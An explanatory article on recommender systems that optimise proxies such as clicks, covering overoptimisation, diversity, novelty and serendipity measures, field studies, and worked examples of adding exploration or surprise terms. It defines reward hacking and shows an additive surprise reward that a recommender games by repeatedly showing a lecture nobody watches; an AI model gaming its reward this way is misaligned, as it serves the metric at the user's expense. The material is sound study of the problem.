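# Adding exploration, diversity and surprise to recommender objectives to limit proxy optimisation

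## What goes wrong when a recommender optimises a proxy, and what is the proposed remedy?

A recommender system picks the few items a particular person will see from a collection too large to look through. It orders the posts in a social media feed and suggests films on a streaming service or products in an online shop, often without the user typing a query. Doing this well requires knowing what each recommendation is worth to the user. Operators can seldom measure that, so they train their systems on what they can record, such as clicks, minutes watched and ratings. One family of remedies adds exploration, diversity or surprise to a training goal based on predicted behaviour. Whether this stops a recommender from raising its recorded numbers at the user's expense depends on what was wrong with the original system.

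### From a billion items to one screen

Most commercial recommenders share a basic design, which Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) describe in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, drawing partly on their own work on large platforms. After moderation removes items that break the platform's rules, the system works in three stages. First, candidate retrieval uses a fast, deliberately over-inclusive method to narrow up to billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit the user. Next, a model called the ranker scores each candidate, usually by how likely the user is to engage with it. Finally, the system assembles the set of items to show. Many systems re-rank at this stage, comparing the top candidates with each other so that one topic or source does not fill the screen. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on industrial recommenders, lists diversity among the business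 objectives at this stage, alongside fairness and monetisation.

The "For You" feed on the social network X is a live example. The company published the code in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported, and the notes that X (2026) issued with a May update set out the steps. Retrieval gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and adds posts from elsewhere that a similarity search matches to the user's history. A neural network then predicts, for each candidate, the probability of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, sharing, lingering, muting and reporting. The score is a weighted sum:

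$$\text{score} = \sum_i \text{weight}_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$$

Actions such as blocking and reporting carry negative weights. A separate step then lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly. The ranker cannot do this itself because X's engineers designed it to score each post independently of the others in the batch, which keeps scores consistent and lets the system store them for reuse. Diversity is a property of a set, so an operator whose ranker scores items independently has to account for it elsewhere in the system.

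Two kinds of objective, engagement and accuracy, dominate the ranking stage and the research on it. Engagement is recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes and return visits. Stray and colleagues add that someone must *think* this behaviour correlates with value to the user, the platform or another party. Academic researchers usually measure accuracy. They hide part of each user's history and check how well the system's recommendations match the items the user consumed or rated highly in that part.

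### Proxies and overoptimisation

Engagement and accuracy are proxies, measurable quantities that a system optimises in place of user value, the worth of a recommendation to the person who gets it. Users can engage with items they don't value. As Milli, Belli and Hardt point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020), someone may reply to a post because it made them angry, click on an item only to find out what it is, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. Some proxies are better than others, and an explicit like is better evidence of value than a click. A proxy can also be less accurate for some people than for others. Stray and colleagues note that if older users read more slowly, time spent on a page will overstate how satisfied they are.

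Optimising a proxy for value goes wrong when the proxy's errors differ between items, because a system that selects items with high scores will then tend to select those the proxy overrates. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If the proxy overstated the value of every item by the same amount, it would still rank the items correctly, and choosing by it would leave the user no worse off.

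Overoptimisation means pushing a proxy so far that it keeps rising while user value falls. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an operational sign of it for language models, and the same test fits recommenders. Let $\pi_t$ be the system's rule for choosing items after $t$ steps of optimisation, $\hat{J}$ its average score on the proxy, and $J$ the average value of its choices as assessed independently. The sign is

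$$\hat{J}(\pi_{t+1}) > \hat{J}(\pi_t) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi_{t+1}) < J(\pi_t).$$

In a video service, this would be a new version of the ranker that raises watch time while surveyed users report being less satisfied. The survey is also imperfect, and Wahi advises researchers to state what their independent assessment measures and not to treat it as infallible.

Reward hacking is the wider notion of earning a high score by exploiting a gap between the proxy and the goal it stands for. The exploit may be present from the start, so that no decline ever appears, or it may raise the score and leave value unchanged. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, cite a formal definition under which hacking occurs only when optimising the proxy strictly lowers the expected true reward. This excludes harmless exploits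 of the metric, which the wider definition includes.

Clickbait was one of the earliest recognised failures of proxy optimisation. Recommenders trained to predict clicks favoured items with attention-grabbing titles, regardless of their content. Yahoo and Facebook responded by adding dwell time, the time a reader spends on a page before returning to the list, and Facebook also looked at the ratio of clicks to shares. Later, most large systems moved to classifiers trained on human-labelled examples of clickbait, which worked better than the hand-made metrics alone. Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell, who recount this history in *What are you optimizing for?*, warn that each fix can create a new problem. For example, a company that moves from optimising clicks to optimising time spent in the app may get less clickbait but more addiction.

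### Not knowing the user, and wanting the wrong thing

A poor feed can have either of two causes, and they call for different treatment.

Suppose a streaming service has shown a subscriber crime dramas and comedies for a year, but she would love documentaries about the sea. The ranker has no data on how she responds to them, so it uses the behaviour of similar users to estimate a 2 per cent chance that she will click on one, when the true figure is 20 per cent. The service therefore never shows her the documentaries, and no click ever corrects the estimate. Retrieval, the stage before ranking, can cause the same problem, since the ranker never scores what retrieval leaves out. In this case the service has too little information about her, even though its goal may be sound.

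Suppose the ranker has two short videos to show the same subscriber, one about a celebrity quarrel and one that teaches some Italian. It correctly predicts that she will click on the quarrel 30 per cent of the time and on the lesson 10 per cent of the time, so it puts the quarrel first. But she regrets the quarrel whenever she watches it and is glad of the lesson. More data on her clicks would not change the order, because the predictions are already right and the mistake is in ranking by clicks.

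The two faults may seem much the same to users, since both can produce a narrow, unsatisfying feed. An operator can tell them apart by showing users a small random sample of items and comparing predicted clicks with actual ones. Inaccurate predictions suggest that the system lacks data. If the predictions are accurate but users are still unhappy with what they clicked on, the proxy is at fault, and more click data will not fix it.

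### Exploration, diversity and surprise

Exploration fills gaps in a system's knowledge of users or items by showing items whose appeal is uncertain. *DEGR* (2026), a re-ranking method for industrial recommenders, adds an exploratory reward to the immediate one because the earlier stages suffer from problems such as cold start (new users or items with no history), slow detection of changed interests, and data drift. An exploring system would sooner or later have shown the subscriber a film about the sea. But it would do nothing about the celebrity quarrel as long as clicks remain the measure of success, and what it learns might even help it find more quarrels.

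Operators add diversity, the difference between the items in one recommended set, for two reasons. The first applies even when clicks are the right goal. If the ranker cannot tell whether the subscriber wants crime or comedy tonight, a set with some of each is more likely to contain something she wants. The second is that operators think a varied set has value that clicks do not measure. *Finding the Right Balance* (2026), a study of search by language models, distinguishes between giving diversity credit in its own right, as much of the evaluation of recommenders does, and giving it credit only through the final result it helps to bring about. A recommender that gets credit for diversity in its own right will score better when its lists grow more varied, whether or not anyone is better off.

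Surprise measures how far an item lies from what a user has consumed or would expect. Adding a surprise term is mainly meant to correct the recommender's goal. Accuracy rewards a system for naming items the user went on to find anyway, so a perfectly accurate recommender could be quite useless. A surprise term gives credit for items the user would not have looked for. On its own it would favour items picked almost at random, so researchers tend to ask for serendipity, which combines surprise with relevance. Novelty is the likelihood that the user does not already know the item, and *Bayesian-Guided Diversity in Sequential Sampling for Recommender Systems* (2025) lists it separately from diversity and serendipity. Ten obscure recordings by the same jazz trio are novel to most listeners but not diverse, and they would hardly surprise a devoted fan of that trio.

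Exploration, diversity and surprise terms are measurable proxies, like the clicks they supplement. Stray and colleagues consider a news service that adds political diversity, hoping to make its readers more tolerant. The plan assumes that readers currently see too little variety and that more variety will make them more tolerant. Stray and colleagues call both assumptions complex and the evidence on them mixed.

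### Did optimising engagement narrow what people heard?

Spotify's podcast recommendations allowed a large-scale test of the first of those assumptions outside politics. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) analysed an experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify users in seventeen countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast there. For two weeks in spring 2019, each user had a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. For the treatment group, a neural network filled the shelf with podcasts it predicted the user would follow, based on their music listening and demographic data. The control group got the ten podcasts most popular among users of the same gender, age group and country. Both shelves were meant only to increase podcast listening.

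Personalisation raised podcast streams per user by 28.90 per cent. Among users who streamed at least one podcast, the diversity of each person's listening was 11.51 per cent lower in the treatment group. Diversity here is entropy over podcast categories, which is zero when all of a person's listening falls into one category and grows as it spreads across more. Diversity across users rose by 5.96 per cent, meaning that people's listening became less alike.

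Holtz and colleagues do not treat the 11.51 per cent fall in individual diversity as a causal effect, because personalised shelves drew in people who would otherwise have streamed nothing, making the streamers in the two groups different sorts of people. They therefore also estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast under either condition, and entropy fell for them too. These people streamed slightly fewer podcasts with the personalised shelf, which means that the growth in listening came from new listeners. Some of the narrowing spread to parts of the app that the experiment did not change, such as search, where individual diversity among streamers was 3.31 per cent lower.

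This is good evidence that personalising for engagement can narrow consumption, at least compared with a list of popular items. But the experiment did not measure how much listeners valued what they heard, so it does not show overoptimisation. Someone who wants only true crime may be happy to be recommended nothing else. Holtz and colleagues cite an observational study of Spotify in which users with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers, but variety may not be the cause. The recommendations also stayed fixed for the two weeks, so the experiment could not show whether a system that retrains on its own results narrows listening further.

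This pattern does not hold everywhere. An earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2019) found roughly the reverse: recommendations left individual diversity unchanged or raised it, and lowered diversity across users. For example, if four people who each bought a different item all end up buying the same two, each person's purchases become more varied while the group's become less varied. Holtz and colleagues attribute the conflict to different algorithms, settings and measures (the earlier study counted product sales, theirs counted categories). In news, according to Stray and colleagues, simulations suggest that optimising engagement could steadily narrow what people see, but personalised news does not seem to be less diverse than what human editors choose.

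### Recommenders as an alignment problem

In AI research, alignment means making a system act on the values of the people it acts for. Vendrov and Nixon applied the idea to feeds in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an essay addressed to effective altruists. They argued that the most popular recommenders optimise numbers only weakly correlated with what users care about, and that work on the problem would carry over to more powerful AI. The workshop paper by Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell defined the "recommender alignment problem" as aligning recommendations with the goals of users, designers and society as a whole. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) returned to the subject under the same title.

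Early critics commented beneath the essay that it offered little evidence that recommenders had caused harm. In 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note conceding that this evidence was "quite weak and speculative", but they held that their main argument did not depend on it. Research on political polarisation shows how hard the question is. Stray and colleagues describe a study in which Americans who were paid to leave social media for several weeks became slightly less polarised on issues, but an attempted replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina found that a measure of ethnic hostility rose after two weeks away. Even a clear result would concern social media as a whole, of which the recommender is one part.

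Alignment is no easier to measure than harm. If a service follows its users' stated wishes and more of them cancel, the wishes may have been insincere, or people may need the service less. Surveys measure user value more closely than clicks do, and Facebook has asked people whether individual posts were worth their time. But the wording of the questions affects the answers, and operators can survey only a small fraction of users. Many companies therefore train models to predict everyone else's answers, and those predictions are another proxy that needs monitoring.

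A simulation avoids the difficulty because the researcher decides what counts as a good outcome. Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, trained recommenders in a toy society, some to maximise engagement and others to serve aligned goals. Those trained to maximise engagement generally left the society worse off than the aligned recommenders did, "but not always".

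## How are diversity, novelty and serendipity measured?

Outside a simulation, researchers have to judge a recommender's diversity or surprise from data they already hold, such as films' genres, how many people have watched each film, and what a particular user has watched before. Most scores are calculated from a distance between items, which is small for two similar films and large for two very different ones. The choice of distance and the choice of formula for combining many distances into one score both affect which recommendations count as diverse.

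### Distances within a list

The usual measure of diversity is intra-list distance, the average distance between all pairs of items in a list. For a list $S$ of $k$ items, where $d(i,j)$ is the distance between items $i$ and $j$, it is

$$\text{ILD}(S) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(i,j).$$

Dispersion, which is less common in research on recommenders, is the smallest distance between any two items in the list:

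$$\text{disp}(S) = \min_{i \neq j} d(i,j).$$

Intra-list distance rewards a list whose items are far apart on average, while dispersion rewards one in which no two items are close together.

Even in a simple case, intra-list distance can score a list with duplicates above one that is evenly spread. Suppose every film has a position on a line from 0 (light comedy) to 1 (bleak drama), and the distance between two films is the gap between their positions. A service that has to pick four films could choose two identical comedies and two identical dramas, {0, 0, 1, 1}, or spread its choices evenly, {0, 1/3, 2/3, 1}. In the first list, four of the six pairs are 1 apart and two are 0 apart, so the average distance is 0.67. In the second, three pairs are 1/3 apart, two are 2/3 apart and one is 1 apart, so the average is 0.56.

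When the four films are placed in order along the line, there are three gaps between neighbours. The middle gap separates two films from the other two, so it adds to the distances between four pairs. Each outer gap separates one film from the other three, so it adds to only three. Since the gaps cannot total more than 1, the score is highest when the middle gap takes up the whole line, leaving two identical films at each end.

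Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion*, proved that this can happen however high the intra-list distance is, because even the list that maximises it may have a dispersion of zero. They then tested this on film ratings from the website MovieLens and Amazon reviews of magazine subscriptions, building lists of up to 128 items by repeatedly adding whichever item raised the chosen measure most. Lists built for intra-list distance reached, on average, only 15 to 42 per cent of the dispersion of lists built for dispersion. Lists built for dispersion kept 94 to 98 per cent of the intra-list distance of lists built for that measure.

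A list's dispersion depends only on its closest pair of items. If distance is based on genre, the score falls to zero as soon as two films have the same genres, however varied the rest are. Almost any long list contains such a pair, so dispersion is of little use for comparing long lists.

As a compromise, Ohsaka and Togashi proposed Gaussian intra-list distance, which transforms each distance before taking the average:

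$$\text{GILD}_\sigma(S) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \sqrt{2 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{d(i,j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)}.$$

The number $\sigma$, called the bandwidth, sets the distance beyond which two items count as different enough. Well above it the term levels off, and moving two items further apart gains almost nothing. A very large bandwidth makes the measure behave like intra-list distance and a very small one makes it behave like dispersion. Applied to the two lists of films, the measures give these scores:

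| Measure | {0, 0, 1, 1} | {0, 1/3, 2/3, 1} |
|---|---|---|
| Intra-list distance | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Dispersion | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gaussian, bandwidth 1 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Gaussian, bandwidth 0.2 | 0.94 | 1.32 |

With a bandwidth of 0.2, the even list scores best. Ohsaka and Togashi recalculate the bandwidth from the distances in the list each time they add an item. That works well for choosing the next item, but it makes scores for finished lists hard to compare, and in one test on artificial data a random list scored highest. They conclude that intra-list distance is unsuitable for either improving or evaluating diversity, and that dispersion is often good for improving diversity but not necessarily for measuring it. Their tests compared the measures with each other and had no users. Near-duplicates clearly waste space in a list of four films, but someone choosing between two similar cameras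 may want to see both.

### Categories and popularity

Entropy, the kind of measure that Holtz and colleagues used in the Spotify experiment, depends on how a person's listening divides between categories. If $p_c$ is the share that falls in category $c$, then

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c.$$

Someone who divides her listening equally among four podcast categories has an entropy of 2 bits. If 70 per cent of her listening is in one category and 10 per cent is in each of the others, it drops to 1.36 bits. Entropy does not measure how different the categories are, so an equal mix of true crime and crime news scores the same as an equal mix of true crime and gardening. It also describes what people consume, which depends on what they can choose from. One simulated recommender scored well on entropy by restricting choice.

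Researchers also calculate entropy over items instead of categories. *Multi-Objective Recommendation in the Era of Generative AI* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines $p$ as the share of recommendations across all users that go to a particular item. A service scores higher when it spreads recommendations more evenly over its catalogue. Coverage, the number of different items that appear in at least one user's recommendations, has a similar purpose. A service could do well on either measure while showing each person ten nearly identical videos, as long as different people got different videos.

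Novelty is usually self-information, which depends only on popularity:

$$\text{novelty}(i) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of users who have consumed } i}{\text{number of users}}.$$

A film has a novelty of 1 bit if half of all users have seen it, and 10 bits if only one in 1,024 has. The formula gives obscure films higher scores, but each film's score is the same for every user, including the few who already know it well.

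### Distance from the user's history

Surprise does depend on the user. A common formula takes the distance between a new item and the most similar item the user already knows. If $E_u$ is the set of items known to user $u$,

$$\text{surprise}(i, u) = \min_{j \in E_u} d(i,j).$$

de Lima and Peres (2018), in *Limits to Surprise in Recommender Systems*, adopted this formula after reviewing six earlier measures. One of the six averages an item's similarity to everything the user knows. Others count an item as unexpected if a simple, obvious recommender would not have suggested it, and one looks for rare combinations of attributes, which makes an item equally surprising to everyone.

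These formulas can rank the same items differently. If a viewer has seen one film at each end of the line from 0 to 1, the minimum-distance formula gives a film at 0.5 a surprise of 0.5, the maximum possible, and gives another film at 1 a surprise of zero. Some methods first average her history into a single point, which here is 0.5. Measured from that point, the film at 0.5 has zero surprise and the film at 1 has a surprise of 0.5, even though it resembles one she has seen.

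The order of recommendations also matters, since each film a user watches makes similar films less surprising. If a user knows only the film at 0, recommending the film at 1 and then the one at 0.5 gives a total surprise of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while the reverse order gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. De Lima and Peres therefore treat surprise as a limited resource that a service can use well or badly. Their "normalised surprise" ranges from 0, the least surprise the available items could provide, to 1, the most.

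All these formulas leave out what the user thought of the item. Bayesian surprise takes it into account by measuring how much an item changes the system's estimate of the user's tastes. Hasan and Bunescu (2023), in *Topic-Level Bayesian Surprise and Serendipity for Recommender Systems*, applied the idea to books. Their model represents a reader's liking for each topic as a normal distribution, with estimated tastes $\mu$ and uncertainty $\Sigma$, and updates it after every rating. The surprise of the book read at time $t$ is

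$$\text{Sur}(u,t) = \text{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_t, \Sigma_t) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(\mu_{t-1}, \Sigma_{t-1})\big),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

For example, a reader rates sea stories from −2 to 2. The estimate of her liking for them is 0 with a variance of 1, and her ratings vary around her true liking, also with a variance of 1. If she gives a sea story a 2, the estimate rises to 1, its variance halves, and the surprise is 0.60. If she gives it a 0, as predicted, the surprise is only 0.10. If she had already rated enough sea stories to reduce the estimate's variance to 0.1, a rating of 2 would produce a surprise of only 0.17. Surprise is therefore higher for unfamiliar topics and unexpected ratings, so a terrible book on a favourite subject can score highly.

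Nobody can compute this kind of surprise until the user has read and rated the book. Hasan and Bunescu therefore look for other readers whose estimated tastes once matched the user's. They then recommend a book that one of those readers later rated highly and was most surprised by.

### How the distance, the clusters and the window change the score

De Lima and Peres tested a single conventional recommender on MovieLens data, using thirteen combinations of a way to represent films and a way to calculate distance. Its average normalised surprise ranged from 0.44 to 0.81, depending on the combination. Two combinations used the same short film descriptions and differed only in the distance formula. Straight-line (Euclidean) distance gave 0.44, and cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, gave 0.74. A score of 0.6 therefore means little unless one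 knows how the researchers measured distance. Even so, a system designed to pick the most surprising films always scored above the conventional one, and a system designed to pick the least surprising always scored below it.

Ohsaka and Togashi found an even wider gap. When they measured distance between Amazon magazines by product category, random lists averaged 97 per cent of the intra-list distance of lists built to maximise it. The figure fell to 14 per cent when they based distance on which customers had reviewed which magazines. A service using the category-based distance could therefore look nearly as diverse as possible by recommending items at random.

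Many services group items into clusters and count an item as surprising when its cluster is new to the user. *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a study from Google, uses this rule with topic clusters. The number of items counted as surprising depends on how fine the clusters are. A film about whales counts as surprising for someone who has only watched films about lions if land and sea animals have separate clusters, but not if both belong to "nature". Entropy has the same problem. A person who watches equal amounts of football and tennis has an entropy of 1 bit if these are separate categories and zero if both count as sport.

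Clusters that a program finds may not match any subject a reader would recognise. Hasan and Bunescu did not have the text of the books, so they used a program to extract 100 topics from readers' reviews on Goodreads. Some of these topics consisted of characters' names, so a novel could seem surprising because of its hero's name. Some reviewers also wrote about the film of the book or about other books by the same author. These two problems caused most of the errors their best models made.

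The history window is the part of a user's past that the calculation includes. Under the minimum-distance formula, a longer history can only lower an item's surprise or leave it unchanged. A return to Westerns may therefore count as a surprise with a one-month window but not with a ten-year one. It is hard to say in general which window length is right. Hasan and Bunescu tried giving less weight to older books in their simplest model, but a plain average over the whole history worked better.

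### Why serendipity has no agreed definition

To score serendipity, Hasan and Bunescu multiply surprise by relevance:

$$\text{Ser}(u,t) = r_t \times \text{Sur}(u,t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reader's rating, shifted from the usual one to five stars to a scale from −2 to 2. A surprising book that she loved gets a high score, a surprising book that she hated gets a negative one, and a predictable favourite ends up near zero. Li and Tuzhilin, whose work Hasan and Bunescu discuss, instead take a weighted sum of an item's predicted rating and its unexpectedness. With a sum, enough surprise can make up for a poor rating.

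Researchers disagree about what serendipity consists of. In work on generative models alone, Hong and colleagues found one study that defines it as low initial interest followed by high satisfaction, another that defines it as "unexpected and diverse", and a third that requires unexpectedness and relevance but not diversity. A definition can also become contradictory when it is turned into a formula. Binst, Michiels and Smets (2025), in *What Is Serendipity?*, point out that researchers often measure relevance as similarity to the user's past choices and novelty as distance from them. If a definition requires both, an item would have to be both close to the user's history and far from it.

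Kotkov, Konstan and colleagues surveyed MovieLens users in 2018 and compared eight definitions of serendipity, all based on relevance, novelty and unexpectedness. A later questionnaire, which Oku (2026) adapted from theirs in *RecField*, illustrates how such definitions differ. A film may be novel because the user had never heard of it, or because the recommendation made her want to watch it. It may be unexpected because she did not expect to like it, would not have found it on her own, usually watches different films, or is surprised that the system chose it. Combining the two kinds of novelty with the four kinds of unexpectedness gives eight definitions. A film can easily be unexpected without being new to the user. For example, a famous musical differs from what a horror fan usually watches, but she has probably known about it for years.

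Binst and colleagues based their definition of serendipity on interviews with users instead of a formula. Between July and December 2024, they asked 17 people in Belgium about things they had discovered on services such as Spotify, Instagram and Netflix. They concluded that people experience serendipity when they come across something, without looking for it, that feels fortuitous, refreshing and enriching. All three qualities are necessary and together sufficient, but each can take several forms. A find may feel fortuitous because it is random, would be hard to come by otherwise, or reveals an interest the user did not know she had. It may be refreshing because it is completely new, is unusual for her, or reconnects her with an old taste. It may be enriching because it is useful, inspiring or touching, among other reasons.

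The usual scores miss parts of this description. A formula based on distance from the user's whole history gives no credit to a rediscovered old favourite, which would be refreshing by the interviewees' accounts. Whether a find is fortuitous depends partly on what the user was doing at the time, since a song she searched for is not fortuitous. A formula that uses only the item and her past choices cannot detect that.

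The study is better evidence of the variety of these experiences than of how common each kind is. Ten of the 17 participants were under 31. Many had no clear idea of serendipity, so the interviewers began by asking about interesting or valuable discoveries, which made it likely that participants would describe serendipity as "enriching". Still, the last interviews, including two in which the researchers showed participants the finished framework, led to no changes to the framework.

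### Comparing scores with what users report

Live experiments can show whether people use a service more when a score goes up, but finding out whether they felt surprised requires asking them. The main public collection of such answers is Serendipity-2018, from the survey by Kotkov and colleagues, which has 2,150 answers from 481 MovieLens users, each about one film. *Can Large Language Models Assess Serendipity in Recommender Systems?* (Tokutake and Okamoto, 2024) counts a film as serendipitous if the user agreed with at least one statement about novelty and at least one about unexpectedness. This rule leaves out unexpected enjoyment, so it covers six of the eight pairs. Under it, 277 of the answers, or 13 per cent, describe a serendipitous film.

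Tokutake and Okamoto then tested whether language models could predict the labels. They gave 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the ten most recent films a user had rated and one recommended film, and asked whether the recommendation was serendipitous, yes or no. The prompt included one example of each answer but no definition of serendipity. The main score was macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to performance on serendipitous and ordinary films. The best result was 0.525, from GPT-3.5 given titles and genres, compared with 0.466 for always answering "no".

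A simple distance formula, which measured how much a film's content differed from that of the user's past films, did almost as well. It scored 0.510, but only with a cut-off chosen in hindsight to give the best result. Unpopularity, the quantity behind the usual novelty score, reached 0.479 with a cut-off chosen the same way, barely better than always answering "no". On this evidence, a high surprise or novelty score is a poor predictor of whether a particular user would call a film serendipitous.

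The models' answers also depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4, given only titles, called so many films serendipitous that it was right only 18 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 scored 0.525 when Tokutake and Okamoto gave it ten past films, 0.478 with three and 0.475 with fifty. All these models are well out of date, so the results do not show what a current one could do. Hong and colleagues describe a later system, SERAL, which uses a language model trained to judge serendipity more as people do. The Chinese shopping site Taobao has put it to use.

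A test of Bayesian surprise was more encouraging but much smaller. Hasan and Bunescu went through 449 books read by four Goodreads users and marked the 54 that introduced a topic new to the reader. Their best Bayesian method scored 56.5 per cent on F1, which combines the share of flagged books that were surprising with the share of surprising books that were flagged. The simple method based on distance from a reader's history scored 42.7 per cent, and random guessing scored 19.5 per cent. But the researchers used reviews and summaries to decide which books were surprising, and never asked the four readers. The test shows that the method can detect new topics, but not whether the readers were surprised.

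In Oku's RecField experiment, users answered questions about the system as a whole and about individual films. RecField is a web application in which people arrange films on a canvas and group them into collections. For each collection, one version suggests other films that share a feature, such as a genre or director, with every film in it. Fifty-seven people in Japan spent about ten minutes organising films they had seen or wanted to see, 29 with the suggestions and 28 without. They marked films that interested them as favourites.

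Oku found no significant difference between the two groups on any of the eight questions about the system as a whole. The largest gap was on whether people sometimes came across unexpected films by chance, which averaged 3.59 out of 5 with suggestions and 3.07 without. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size. It compared suggestions with no suggestions, so it does not test whether raising a computed serendipity score would make users feel more serendipity.

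People who had the suggestions did give their individual favourites higher marks for making them want to watch the film (4.02 against 3.61) and for broadening their preferences (3.16 against 2.61). Marks for novelty and unexpectedness were low in both groups and did not differ significantly. These comparisons treat 198 ratings as independent even though each person rated up to five films, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Only 15 of the 108 films rated in the group with suggestions came directly from the suggested lists. The other 93 also got higher marks on the same two questions than the other group's films. Oku's explanation is that the lists prompted people to explore further on their own and to reconsider films they already knew, an effect that a score computed from the lists would not measure.

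## How is such a term added to a recommender?

Engineers can use a measure of diversity or surprise at different points in a recommender. They can include it in the reward that a model learns from, which changes what the system optimises. They can use it to choose items to try out, which changes what the system learns. They can also use it to reorder a finished list, which directly changes only what users see.

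These choices lead to different recommendations even in a small catalogue. Suppose a viewer has watched only crime and comedy, and a streaming service can show her three of the five programmes below. The ranker has accurately predicted how likely she is to watch each one.

| Programme | Topic | Predicted engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Detective series | Crime | 0.30 |
| Heist film | Crime | 0.28 |
| Sitcom | Comedy | 0.20 |
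| Whale documentary | Nature | 0.12 |
| Tax lecture | Tax | 0 |

Going by engagement alone, the service would show her the detective series, the heist film and the sitcom.

### Changing the reward

Chen and colleagues tried several changes to the reward in a Google recommender that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the rewards that follow its choices. For a user with history $s$, the model gives each item $a$ in a catalogue of 10 million a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. Training adjusts these probabilities to increase $J(\pi)$, the total engagement the model can expect to earn over time. An entropy bonus adds a second goal, which is to keep the probabilities spread out:

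$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) + \alpha \sum_s H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)).$$

Here $H$ is again entropy, but calculated over the model's probabilities for items (with natural logarithms) instead of over categories, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the term. For a single choice, the best compromise between reward and entropy gives each item a probability proportional to $\exp(r_i/\alpha)$, where $r_i$ is its expected reward. Without the entropy term, the detective series would get all the probability. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the five programmes get 42, 34, 15, 7 and 2 per cent, in the order of the table. With $\alpha = 0.5$, they get 25, 24, 20, 17 and 14 per cent. The effect of $\alpha$ depends on the size of the rewards, so these values are not comparable with the 0.1 and 0.5 that Chen and colleagues tried in live experiments.

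The entropy bonus gives some protection against errors in the reward, but it doesn't depend on topics or on what the viewer has already seen. It treats the two crime programmes as no more alike than any other pair, and it gives even the tax lecture some probability.

A surprise reward is more selective. The additive form pays the system extra for every surprising recommendation:

$$r = r_{\text{engagement}} + c \times \text{surprise}.$$

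Let surprise be 1 if the viewer has never watched anything on the topic and 0 if she has, and let each programme she watches earn a reward of 1. With $c = 0.4$, the whale documentary has an expected reward of 0.12 + 0.4 = 0.52, the tax lecture 0.40 and the detective series 0.30. The service now ranks the tax lecture second, although there is no chance she will watch it. It earns the 0.4 bonus just for showing the lecture, and because she never watches it, the topic stays new and the service can keep earning the bonus indefinitely.

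A smaller weight would avoid this. Any $c$ between 0.08 and 0.28 brings in the whale documentary and leaves out the tax lecture. But that range depends on the predictions for these five programmes, so it would be different for another viewer.

Chen and colleagues chose a multiplicative form instead, which increases the reward only if the user engages with the surprising item:

$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} c \times R_{\text{engagement}}(s,a) & \text{if } a \text{ leads to a new interest,} \\ R_{\text{engagement}}(s,a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

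Here $R_{\text{engagement}}$ is the user's engagement with the item plus their discounted engagement with whatever they consume afterwards. It is zero if the user ignores the item. With $c = 4$, the value Chen and colleagues used in live experiments, the whale documentary scores 4 × 0.12 = 0.48 and moves into first place. The tax lecture scores zero for any value of $c$.

The multiplicative form cannot promote an item that nobody engages with, but it can promote one that people click on and regret, because the system still measures whether they liked the surprise by the original proxy. If the viewer had never watched celebrity gossip, her click on a video about a celebrity quarrel would earn four times the usual reward, even if she regretted it.

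How often the multiplier applies depends on the clusters and the history window. Chen and colleagues grouped items into 10,000 clusters, based on which ones people tended to consume one after another. In their data, 36 per cent of recorded choices counted as new interests with a one-day window, 19 per cent with a one-week window and 12 per cent with a one-year window. The live version used the one-week window.

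They also tried adding a marker to each item in the user's history, showing whether the item was both surprising and successful when the user found it. The marker does not change the reward. It is meant to help the model learn from a newly discovered interest and act on it in later recommendations.

Changing the reward affects only the model trained on it. In these experiments, that model retrieved hundreds of candidates and passed them to a separate ranker. If that ranker sorted the five programmes by predicted engagement, the whale documentary would drop back to fourth place.

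### Rearranging the list

Maximal marginal relevance, which Carbonell and Goldstein introduced in 1998, works after the ranker has finished. It builds a list one item at a time, each time adding the item with the highest value of

$$\lambda \times \text{relevance}(i) - (1-\lambda) \times \max_{j \in S} \text{similarity}(i,j),$$

where $S$ is the list so far and $\lambda$ is a number from 0 to 1. At 1 only relevance matters, and lower values penalise similarity more heavily. In a recommender, relevance is usually the ranker's score.

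In this example, two programmes have a similarity of 1 if they share a topic and 0 otherwise. The detective series comes first in any case. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the heist film then scores 0.9 × 0.28 − 0.1 = 0.152, and the sitcom ranks above it with 0.18. The heist film still ranks third, ahead of the whale documentary (0.108), so the viewer sees the same three programmes in a different order. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the heist film's score falls to −0.36 and the whale documentary replaces it.

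| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement alone | Detective series | Heist film | Sitcom |
| Maximal marginal relevance, $\lambda = 0.9$ | Detective series | Sitcom | Heist film |
| Maximal marginal relevance, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Detective series | Sitcom | Whale documentary |
| Additive surprise, $c = 0.4$ | Whale documentary | Tax lecture | Detective series |
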